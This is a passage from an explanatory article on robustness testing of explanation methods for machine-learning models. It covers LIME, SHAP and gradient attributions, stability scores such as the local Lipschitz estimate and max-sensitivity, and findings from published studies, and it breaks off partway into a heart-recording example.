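# Robustness testing of explanation methods: what it shows, what it costs, and how far it depends on the perturbations chosen

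## What is an explanation method, and what does a robustness test do to it?

An explanation method is a procedure that takes an AI model and one of its inputs and estimates which parts of the input led to the output. Such methods exist because most modern models are black boxes. A neural network combines its inputs through thousands to billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a particular output off those numbers. Anyone who wants a reason has to use a separate tool afterwards, and that tool can be wrong. A robustness test checks whether an explanation method is reliable by changing the input slightly, running the method again and measuring how much the explanation changes.

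A lender in the United States who refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice giving the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe proposals to use explanation methods to write these notices when the lender's model is a black box. They argue that the stated reasons must then be faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how the model behaved on that application.

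### A loan and a photograph

Most robustness tests deal with feature attribution, which explains a prediction by giving each input feature a number for its contribution. In a loan application, the features are table columns for income, missed payments and years in the current job. Suppose a bank's model predicts a 70 percent chance of repayment for the average applicant and 45 percent for this one. A feature attribution divides the 25-point gap among the columns. It might attribute a 22-point drop to missed payments, a 5-point drop to low income and a 2-point rise to a long spell in the same job. The bank would then list missed payments first in its notice to the applicant.

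In a photograph, the features are pixels or patches of neighbouring pixels. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow. When it misclassified a husky as a wolf, the explanation highlighted the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. If the method had highlighted the animal's ears instead, the students might well have kept trusting a classifier that was only detecting snow.

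When an attribution gives a number to every pixel, people usually draw the numbers over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map.

### How the main methods work

Plain gradients are the oldest of the methods in common use. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a network's score for a class with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large derivatives count as important. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map of derivatives.

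However, the gradient can miss a feature's contribution. Suppose a model's output climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the feature no importance, although the feature produced the entire output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which fix this. The user picks a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature from baseline to input. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline.

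Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that gradients can fluctuate sharply between images that look the same to a person and that the network classifies correctly. To address this, their method adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy version and averages the maps. They saw little further change beyond about 50 versions.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method used in the husky example. It blanks out random subsets of the words or image patches, records the model's prediction for each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

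SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's contribution is the average change when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, while Deep SHAP passes contributions back through the layers of a neural network.

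These methods differ in the access they need. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Deep SHAP need the model's internals. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only to feed in inputs and read the outputs, so they also work on a model that has no usable gradients, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees), or on one that a vendor keeps secret. However, they need more model queries, each of which is one run of the model on one input. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 calls to the network per explanation, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues set LIME to 15,000 samples in their experiments.

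### The test in five steps

The usual test treats the model as fixed and asks about the explanation method.

1. Pick an input, such as one loan application or one photograph.
2. Make perturbed copies of it. For a photograph this can mean a little random noise on every pixel; for a loan application, a slightly different income.
3. Run the model on the copies and discard those whose predicted label has changed.
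4. Run the explanation method on the original and on each remaining copy.
5. Compare each copy's explanation with the original's.

The tester then repeats this over many inputs. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, used three sets of records. One was the German Credit data, in which a model has to classify 1,000 clients of a German bank as good or bad risks. For each dataset and model, they drew 100 inputs and made 50 copies of each, so every method tested had to produce 5,100 explanations. They included a method that assigned importance at random as a control.

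Recent practice is much the same. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) applies the procedure to software that detects intrusions in networks of connected devices, using 100 records of network traffic, half of them attacks. It makes ten candidate copies of each record and uses at most five for any one model. It perturbs only nine continuous quantities, such as the traffic rate, on a scale of one hundredth of each quantity's interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values). On-or-off fields stay unchanged, which makes sense because a protocol flag has no nearby value to move to.

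In step 2, the tester chooses how to make the copies. Some testers draw them at random, and others search for the copy that changes the explanation most. The type of change can also vary. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) mentions a study of SHAP by Pawlicki that shuffled feature values, replaced them with the median or added noise.

The test would make little sense without the filter in step 3. If a slightly higher income turns a refusal into an approval, a good explanation ought to change too. The filter can remove many copies. In an example from *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel led the model to misclassify about half of the copies of an image, and noise of at most 0.06 raised the share to 85 percent. Some testers use stricter filters. The intrusion-detection test, for example, keeps a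 copy only if the model gives it the same label with similar confidence.

For step 5, the tester needs a measure of similarity. A simple one is the overlap between the five most important features before and after the perturbation.

### Why test stability at all?

A robustness test measures stability, or whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. The bank's customer cares about whether the explanation is correct, which stability measures only indirectly. A direct check would compare the explanation with the right answer, but for a complex model the right answer is usually unavailable.

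An explanation can be checked directly when the model is very simple. Ribeiro and colleagues trained small classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. But people hardly need an explanation method for a model that simple, and LIME's success there is only weak evidence that it would work on a deep network.

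Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle which explanation of it is right. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. When the input changes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, where the first number is always the smaller, so it gives that number all the credit. SHAP's rule changes one number at a time and averages the credit over both orders. Whichever number changes last produces the whole rise, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

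Such disagreements are common on real models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of this kind defines importance through its own assumptions, for example about what it means for a feature to be absent.

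Without an answer key, researchers have fallen back on properties that a good explanation should have whatever its content. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists stability among them, next to the still more basic demand that identical inputs receive identical explanations. The attraction is practical. A stability test compares one explanation with another, so it can run on any model for which the method produces explanations at all. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then, a minute later, 76 has a fault, and one can tell without knowing the person's weight. (A scale that shows 70 twice may still be wrong, and Stefanowski adds the same caution about explanations.)

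*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial supervisors, also lists instability and the lack of a ground truth as separate limitations of current explanation techniques.

The case for demanding stable explanations goes back to *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). Agarwal and colleagues credit the paper with the first formal measure of stability for explanations of single predictions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave two reasons for demanding stability.

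One is that an explanation of a point should hold near that point. Suppose the bank refuses two applicants who are identical except that one earns 2,400 euros a month and the other 2,410. The first is told that missed payments were decisive, and the second that the short time in the job was. Each statement might be accurate for its own exact row of numbers, but neither helps an applicant or the bank understand much about how the model treats people in that position. People do read explanations as applying to similar cases. A refused applicant wants to know what to change, which is a question about nearby inputs.

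The other reason robustness matters is that some explanations are themselves small models, which people might use in place of the large one. For example, someone might use LIME's linear model to predict what the bank's system would do with one fewer missed payment. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that a simplified model can approximately replace the true one within a small neighbourhood if it is robust there. If LIME returns quite different coefficients for a nearby input, the coefficients from the original point are a poor guide to what the system does at that input.

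Both arguments are reasonable, I think most readers would grant, for a model that itself behaves much the same across the neighbourhood.

### A stable explanation is not a stable prediction

Robustness has an older use in machine learning, where it describes predictions. A robust classifier keeps its answer when someone changes the input slightly, even if that person is trying to fool it. Kiourti and colleagues point out that testers of explanations often borrow their perturbations from work on robust prediction, which makes it easy to confuse robust explanations with robust predictions. A model can have either one without the other.

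An explanation can change greatly while the prediction barely changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took a photograph of a bull mastiff and searched for a small perturbation that would change its saliency map. The two photographs looked almost identical, and the network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, yet the maps were strikingly different. A simple function shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's output is 0.73 + 0.001 sin(1000*x*), which always stays between 0.729 and 0.731. Its slope is cos(1000*x*), which can go from 1 to −1 when *x* changes by only about 0.003. A method that reports the slope can therefore give the feature a strongly positive score at one point and a strongly negative score right beside it.

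An explanation can also be stable when the prediction is fragile. A linear credit model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and refuses everyone below a cut-off. For an applicant just below the cut-off, a few euros of extra income flip the decision. The plain gradient consists of the fixed weights, so the explanation is the same for every applicant. Step 3 discards the copies with flipped decisions, so a robustness test of the explanation would not detect the prediction's fragility.

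The procedure has faced two objections from the start. It takes a lot of computation, because each copy needs its own explanation, and its result may depend on which perturbations the tester chose.

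## How is stability turned into a number?

A tester who uses an explanation method on one loan application and 50 slightly altered copies gets 51 lists of numbers. To compare the stability of two methods, the tester has to reduce each method's lists to a score. This requires a measure of how far apart two explanations are and a rule for combining the distances from many copies. The best-known scores differ mainly in the rule, so this section covers the rule first, using straight-line distance as the measure for now.

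### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took their score from calculus. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. They treated the explanation method as the function and looked for the multiple that holds near one particular input:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

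Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is a changed copy, and $\phi(x)$ is the explanation of $x$, a list with one number per feature. The neighbourhood $B_\varepsilon(x)$ contains every input within radius $\varepsilon$ of $x$, except $x$ itself, which would make the formula divide by zero. The double bars with a small 2 stand for Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The fraction therefore divides the size of the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input. A score of 5 means that, for at least one input in the neighbourhood, the explanation changes five times as much as the input does.

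The formula covers only a neighbourhood of the input because nobody expects very different inputs to have similar explanations. It takes the maximum ratio within that neighbourhood, which makes this a worst-case test. Testers can rarely compute that maximum exactly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set the radius to 0.1 and had a search program try up to 200 altered copies of each input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The search returns the largest ratio it finds, so the true maximum may be higher.

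The search also invents inputs, which makes little sense when the columns hold categories. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran into this with COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States. For such data they proposed a second version that uses only neighbours found in the dataset:

$$\tilde{L}_X(x) = \max_{x' \in X,\; 0 < \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \varepsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

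$X$ is the set of available records, about 600 in their case. A computer can go through all the pairs, so no search is needed. They describe this version as weaker. It cannot detect a jump between two records, and a record with no neighbour inside the radius gets no score.

### A model with two inputs

To illustrate the ratio, suppose a model takes two numbers and outputs the larger one, max(*x*₁, *x*₂), and the explanation is its gradient. At the input (1.00, 0.99), raising the first number slightly raises the output by the same amount, while changing the second slightly has no effect, so the explanation is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00), the roles are reversed and the explanation is (0, 1). The output is 1.00 in both cases.

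The two explanations differ by 1 in each entry, so the distance between them is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The inputs differ by 0.01 in each entry, a distance of about 0.0141, so the ratio of the explanation distance to the input distance is 100.

A single pair of inputs gives only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz estimate. Starting from (1.00, 0.99), the second number becomes the larger one just beyond (0.995, 0.995), which is 0.0071 away. By then the explanation has changed by the full 1.41, so the ratio is about 200. The ratio reaches 2,000 from (1.000, 0.999), and it grows without limit as the starting point approaches the line where the two numbers are equal.

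Many real networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output max(0, *z*) for an input *z*. The gradient of such a network is constant within a region of inputs and jumps at the border to the next, as it does here. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) points out that the local Lipschitz ratio can therefore be infinite for gradient explanations.

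### Max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity

Their alternative, max-sensitivity, leaves out the division:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(x, r) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert$$

Here $r$ is the radius, and the other symbols mean the same as before. In the two-number model, max-sensitivity is 1.41 for any radius that reaches across the line and 0 for any smaller one, however close the input is to the line. More generally, the score stays finite as long as the explanation's values do. Max-sensitivity can never exceed the radius times the local Lipschitz ratio. For a radius of 0.02 around (1.00, 0.99), that limit is 0.02 × 200 = 4, well above the actual 1.41.

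Dropping the division also loses information about how far the input had to move to change the explanation. An explanation that flips when the input moves by 0.001 can get the same max-sensitivity as one that drifts gradually and changes by the same amount only at the edge of the neighbourhood.

Sarpong and Commey describe max-sensitivity as a now standard measure. In the original experiments, Yeh and colleagues made 50 random copies of each image, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, and kept the largest change in the explanation. They first rescaled every explanation to length 1, so that a method would not look unstable just because its numbers were large. Max-sensitivity is defined as a worst-case test, but the random draws make it behave partly like an average-case one. If 1 percent of the neighbourhood produces a bad explanation, 50 random copies will miss it about 60 percent of the time.

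The matching average-case score appears in Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*:

$$\mu_A(x, r) = \int_{z \in N_r} D(\phi(x), \phi(z)) \, P_x(z) \, dz$$

$N_r$ is the set of neighbours $z$ within the radius that receive the same prediction as $x$. $D$ is the tester's chosen distance between explanations, and $P_x(z)$ is the probability of drawing $z$. In practice, testers draw some neighbours at random and average the distances.

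To compute average-sensitivity for the two-number model, we draw points evenly from a disc of radius 0.02 around (1.00, 0.99). We ignore the condition on predictions because this model outputs a number, not a label. About 28 percent of the disc lies beyond the line. Explanations there are 1.41 away from the explanation at (1.00, 0.99), and the rest are identical to it, so average-sensitivity is about 0.40. The same method, model and input score 200, 1.41 or 0.40, depending on the formula.

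Testers often report the last two together. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, computed both on 32 datasets with Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations. They made 20 copies of each record. They kept the maximum because one large deviation can matter in a high-stakes setting even when the average looks acceptable.

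### How to compare two explanations

Euclidean distance is only one way to tell how far apart two explanations are. Take the refused loan applicant from the previous section, and suppose that two nearby applicants, A and B, receive the attributions below (in percentage points):

| | Missed payments | Income | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −22 | −5 | +2 |
| Applicant A | −17 | −9 | +1 |
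| Applicant B | −26 | −2 | +3 |

Each of the three rows adds up to −25, so the model treats the three people alike. Which of the two explanations is closer to the original?

B does better on both measures. Its Euclidean distance is 5.1, against 6.5 for A, and its cosine similarity is 0.99, against 0.97 for A (1 is a perfect match). Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists and ignores their overall size.

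The other common measures use only the order of the features, ranked here by absolute value. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. A keeps the whole order and scores 1. In B, income and time in the job have swapped places, so two of the three pairs keep their order and one switches, which gives 0.33. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the original top *k* features that remain in the top *k*. With *k* = 2, A keeps both features and scores 1, while B keeps one and scores 0.5.

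So B scores better on two measures and A on the other two. An analyst who reads only the two most influential columns would rely on the rankings, whereas someone who uses the numbers in a further calculation would care more about the distances. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) reports top-*k* overlap, Kendall's correlation and cosine similarity side by side, which at least lets readers see when the results differ.

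"Overlap" has more than one definition. *More Than Words* (2021), a study of explanations for text classifiers, uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. Applicant B's top two and the original's top two share one of three distinct features, so the Jaccard index is 0.33, while the simple overlap was 0.5.

For saliency maps, testers can also use structural similarity, which engineers developed to judge the quality of compressed images. It slides a small window over both maps and compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. Two identical maps score 1. Because it compares small areas, it takes some account of the shapes in a map, which a pixel-by-pixel distance ignores.

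### When the important pixels move by one

On images, top-*k* overlap has the weakness that it can be 0 even when two maps look the same to a person. Suppose the ten most important pixels form a thin vertical line along the edge of a petal, and a perturbation shifts the line one column to the right. The two maps then have none of their top ten pixels in common.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this happens often enough to distort the literature. They found that, by the usual measures, random noise could look as damaging to an explanation as a perturbation designed to damage it.

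Their remedy is to accept near misses. Let $S_k$ be the set of the top *k* pixels in the original map and $T_k$ the same set after the perturbation. Ordinary overlap is $|S_k \cap T_k| / k$, the number of pixels in both sets divided by *k*. Kamath and colleagues put a square window around each pixel in one of the sets and count how many pixels of the other set fall inside a window:

$$\frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}$$

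$N_w(S_k)$ is the area the windows cover. Each window reaches *w* pixels in every direction, so *w* = 1 gives 3-by-3-pixel squares. With that setting, the line that moved by one column scores 1. For rank correlations, each pixel's value is replaced by the average over its window before ranking.

Windows raise the scores considerably. Ordinary overlap was 0.14 for one photograph of a flower after a perturbation designed to displace the top 1,000 pixels. Windows of 5 by 5 pixels raised it to 0.40 or 0.62, depending on which map they were applied to. Average overlap rose from near 40 percent to above 90 percent with windows of only 3 by 3 on two datasets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

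Kamath and colleagues also noticed that the top pixels tend to cluster in one part of an image even when several parts matter. So they proposed choosing pixels one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and excluding the window around each chosen pixel from later choices. For the flower, spreading out the pixels this way and allowing 5-by-5 windows raised the stability score from 0.14 to 0.95.

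Some of this increase is automatic. Kamath and colleagues prove that a wider window can never lower the score, and a wide enough window would give any two maps a perfect match. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.26 by ordinary overlap, 0.71 with windows of 7 by 7 pixels, and 0.84 when the pixels were also spread out. Images for such a network usually measure 224 by 224 pixels. If the test used the top 1,000 pixels, as their other ImageNet tests did, the windows around the spread-out pixels cover at least about a third of the image and possibly nearly all of it. An unrelated map could therefore score 0.3 or much more by chance, and the 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing that chance level.

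They also asked people to compare pairs of maps, and reported that about 70 percent of the results agreed with their window-based measure and 30 percent with ordinary overlap. But they counted a response in favor of their own measure if the participant found the two maps the same, found them different but both relatable to the image, or preferred the map from the perturbed image. Only a preference for the original map counted for ordinary overlap. The 70 percent is therefore weaker evidence for their measure than it seems, though the survey does suggest that people often overlook small shifts.

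The right amount of tolerance depends on the use. *SAM* (2020), a study of how explanation methods react to their own settings, cautions that maps which look consistent can still differ pixel by pixel, which may be a problem for applications that need pixel-level precision. Finding the edge of a tumour might be one such application. Tolerating small shifts in position also doesn't work for tables, because the column next to income may measure something unrelated.

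### Variation without any perturbation

Random sampling can make two explanations differ even when the inputs are identical, but all of these measures attribute the difference to the inputs. LIME, for example, draws new random samples on every run. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two runs of LIME producing different maps for the same photograph and classifier. Plain gradients involve no sampling, so they return the same map each time.

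A tester first has to measure how much explanations vary when the input is unchanged, by explaining the same input several times and comparing the runs. Suppose two LIME explanations of the same applicant differ by 0.30 on average, and explanations of the applicant and a perturbed copy differ by 0.32. The perturbation has added almost nothing to the difference, although a score of 0.32 on its own would look like sensitivity to the perturbation.

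A missing control distorts the local Lipschitz estimate most. If two runs on the same input give explanations that differ by 0.05, and the tester compares the input with a copy at a distance of 0.001, the ratio is around 50 even if the model is linear and the same explanation is correct everywhere. The sampling noise stays the same as the distance shrinks, so closer copies give even larger ratios, and a search for the highest ratio will favour them.

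Testers can make the runs agree by fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the perturbation, but a bank that uses a different seed may still give the applicant a different reason.

*More Than Words* includes a repeat-run test. It explains the same text several times with the same model and measures how much the highest-ranked parts of the text overlap across runs.

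Changing a method's settings, such as the number of samples or the size of the patches, can also change its explanation of the same input. A catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes how to test for this by explaining one input under several settings and measuring how similar the results are. *SAM* found that heat maps made with different patch sizes had low similarity, averaged over its images, on all three of the similarity measures it used. The catalogue also mentions using the test to choose a setting, by adjusting it step by step until the explanations stop changing and then working in that range.

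### From repeated explanations to a test of significance

Gan and colleagues developed a statistical test called MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution) to find which features stay important across several explanations of one input. It adds random noise to an image, by default ten times, and generates an explanation for each noisy copy. For each pixel, it counts how many of the ten explanations give a score above a threshold. An algorithm sets the threshold by splitting the scores into a high group and a low group.

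If a pixel's median score were exactly at the threshold, each explanation would have an even chance of scoring it above the threshold, like a coin toss. Nine or more out of ten would do so 1.1 percent of the time, and eight or more 5.5 percent of the time. At the usual 5 percent level, a pixel therefore needs at least nine scores out of ten above the threshold to count as significantly important. By the same reasoning, a pixel with at most one score above it counts as significantly unimportant, and the rest stay undecided. The test assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, which is useful when each explanation takes a lot of computation and there are only ten of them.

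MeTFA tests each pixel separately, so chance alone can produce a fair number of "important" ones. If all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image had medians exactly on the threshold, about 540 would pass. MeTFA also changes the input and lets the explanation method resample at the same time, so the result mixes the effect of the perturbation with ordinary run-to-run variation and cannot replace the control on an unchanged input.

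Gan and colleagues use the same idea to make explanations steadier. They compute a confidence interval for each pixel's median score and average only the scores inside it. They tried this with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes. Over 100 images, the average standard deviation of a pixel's score under noise fell from 0.116 to about 0.05. Each steadier explanation requires ten ordinary ones.

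*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) keeps the input fixed and measures only how scores vary between runs. It runs an explanation method 50 times on one record, so each feature gets 50 scores. For any two features, it measures how separate their sets of scores are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). A ranking is *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number for which every pair among the top *k* features reaches a chosen separation, 0.9 in the main experiments.

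If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.9 requires the two averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Suppose each feature's contribution varies across repeated runs on the loan application with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two features then need to be about 8 points apart. Missed payments (22 points) and income (5 points) are 17 points apart, but income and time in the job (2 points) are only 3 apart, so the ranking is 2-stable. Income and time in the job could still swap places in another run, because the definition compares only features within the top *k*. A variant in the paper's appendix addresses this by comparing the top group with all the features outside it.

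In tests of a random forest on four tabular datasets, SHAP's *k* was at least as high as LIME's for every record in two of the datasets, and for 74 and 96 percent of records in the other two. In the first two datasets, SHAP had enough samples to give practically the same answer each time, so the comparison depends on the sampling budget as well as on the methods. A low *k* is not necessarily a defect. If two features matter equally, a faithful method that involves any sampling will keep swapping their order between runs.

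### Why no score is good in itself

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that the local Lipschitz estimate has no single ideal value. They use their scores only to compare methods with one another, not to set a pass mark such as an estimate below 10.

The choice of units alone rules out a pass mark. Suppose the inputs to the max(*x*₁, *x*₂) model are lengths in metres, and we convert them to centimetres while leaving the output in metres. The inputs are now (100, 99) and (99, 100), a distance of 1.41 instead of 0.0141. The gradient per centimetre is a hundredth of the gradient per metre, so the explanations are 0.0141 apart instead of 1.41. The ratio drops from 100 to 0.01, although the model and the method haven't changed. The ratio is unitless, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it, only if the features have no units, for instance after standardisation.

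Max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity also depend on the scale of the explanations. Pereira and colleagues note that both measures have a lower limit of 0 and no upper limit. Rescaling every explanation to length 1 creates an upper limit of 2, since two lists of length 1 can be at most that far apart. To compare scores, readers need to know whether the testers rescaled the explanations. For plain gradients on ordinarily trained digit classifiers, Yeh and colleagues report a max-sensitivity of 0.56 in their main results and 2.32 in an appendix. The second figure is above 2, so it presumably comes from explanations on another scale, and the roughly fourfold gap should not be read as a difference in stability.

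A score of 0 is not a safe target, because a method that gave every input the same explanation would reach it. The score also depends on the model, since a gradient scores 0 on any linear model and much higher on one whose slope changes sharply. For this reason, some testers scale the score by the change in the model's output or, like Kiourti and colleagues, count only neighbours with nearly the same output. The radius and the number of copies also affect the result, because increasing either can raise a maximum but not lower it.

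Stability scores are most useful for comparing explanation methods on the same model and inputs, with the same perturbations, distance measure and scaling. A bank that needs a pass mark could set one for its own purpose, such as requiring the two main reasons in a refusal notice to stay the same in at least 95 of 100 nearby applications.

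## What has robustness testing revealed that other checks miss?

Robustness tests have shown that an explanation can change a great deal while the prediction, the model's confidence and the input's appearance stay almost the same. Measuring accuracy can't reveal this, because accuracy depends only on the predictions. Looking at explanations one at a time doesn't help much either, because someone who sees a convincing saliency map that highlights a tumour can't tell whether an almost identical scan would have produced a different map.

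In some fields, researchers still judge explanations mostly by eye. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a 2026 review, covers 32 studies that explained models of three-dimensional scans. Only four evaluated the explanations with numbers. The other 28 mainly inspected the maps visually, compared them with known anatomy, or reported no separate evaluation.

### Tables, digits and a dog

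Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on artificial data with only two features. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier. For a small neural network, the explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring points, and LIME's often conflicted with SHAP's.

They next tested LIME and SHAP on standard tabular datasets, leaving out the paper's other methods because those need access to a model's internals. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and searched near individual test records for the input with the highest local Lipschitz ratio. In a dataset of Boston house prices, they found two inputs that were extremely close together but had considerably different explanations. Worst-case pairs like this show how far explanations can diverge, but they don't show how often this happens.

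All seven methods in the paper took part in a test on handwritten digits. Besides LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, these were:

- gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value;
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network's layers;
- occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the score changes.

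Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made three noisy versions of one digit. The network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations changed, dramatically so for LIME and occlusion. When they searched for the worst perturbation of each of 100 digits, every method was significantly affected, LIME most of all. They attributed LIME's result to the fact that it scores a few large patches of an image, so a slight change in the input can add or remove a whole patch.

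They concluded that methods which only query the model are less stable than methods which use gradients, but the comparison was uneven. The search had a smaller budget for LIME and SHAP, so it was more likely to miss their worst cases. On the other hand, the paper reports no repeated runs on an unchanged input, so part of the variation in their explanations may have come from random sampling rather than the perturbation.

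The bull mastiff from the first section, whose saliency map changed markedly while its predicted probability barely moved, comes from the paper's last experiment. That experiment covered only a few images because searching on full-size photographs took so much computation. The example shows that such a change is possible on a realistic network, but not how common it is.

### 512 photographs with unchanged labels

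Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) provided evidence on a larger scale in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and explained them with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. (DeepLIFT passes contributions back through a network by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input.) Their perturbations never changed a label and hardly changed the network's confidence.

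The mildest test randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by 8, about 3 percent of the usual range from 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most salient pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards for all three methods.

Two unrelated maps of a 224-by-224 image would share about 2 percent of their top 1,000 pixels by chance, so the maps still had a good deal in common. Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that random noise did not substantially change the maps' overall shape, although small areas were sensitive. This fits the later finding by Kamath and colleagues that ordinary overlap scores drop when a map shifts by only a pixel or two. Someone who only wants to know whether the network responded to the dog or to the background would probably get the same answer from both maps, but someone who reads meaning into a small cluster of pixels could easily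 be misled.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that perturbations chosen to disrupt explanations changed them far more than random ones did. After one such perturbation to a photograph of a trailer truck, the network still recognised the truck, but all three explanation methods highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to disrupt. A worst-case test can therefore show an auditor that someone could make a model's explanations misleading without changing its decisions.

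Influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training examples affected it most, have the same problem as saliency maps. Ghorbani and colleagues tested them on a network that tells roses from sunflowers, using 200 test images. After a perturbation of size 8 found by search, only 2 of the 5 most influential training images were still in the top 5 on average. For one sunflower image, the perturbation changed the top training images from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower. Random noise had much less effect. At a size of about 10, the rank correlation between the influences before and after was still 0.8.

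Testing whether the model's *predictions* are robust would not necessarily catch any of this. For 1,000 small images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction of change that disturbs the explanation most with the one that disturbs the prediction most. For a very simple network the two coincide, but for deeper networks they can be at right angles. A search for inputs that fool the classifier may then never come near the inputs that upset its explanations. (The cause lies in how sharply the network's output curves, which raises the question of whether the explanation method is to blame at all.)

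### Rejecting a method that looked good

A study of heart recordings shows that a stability test can reverse the conclusion drawn from another check. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained networks to recognise heartbeats that carry a risk of a dangerous rhythm. One network received each heartbeat as a plain black trace, while the other received the same trace with the area under the relevant section filled with colours that reflect the risk. The researchers applied eight explanation methods to 125 at-risk heartbeats from 17 people with epilepsy, and to 49 more from a later visit.

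Their localisation score measures how far an explanation concentrates on the medically relevant part of the heartbeat. For the plain-trace network at the first visit, LRP scored 0.825, the second-best of the eight. A team that chose its method by whether the maps highlight the right place might well have picked LRP.

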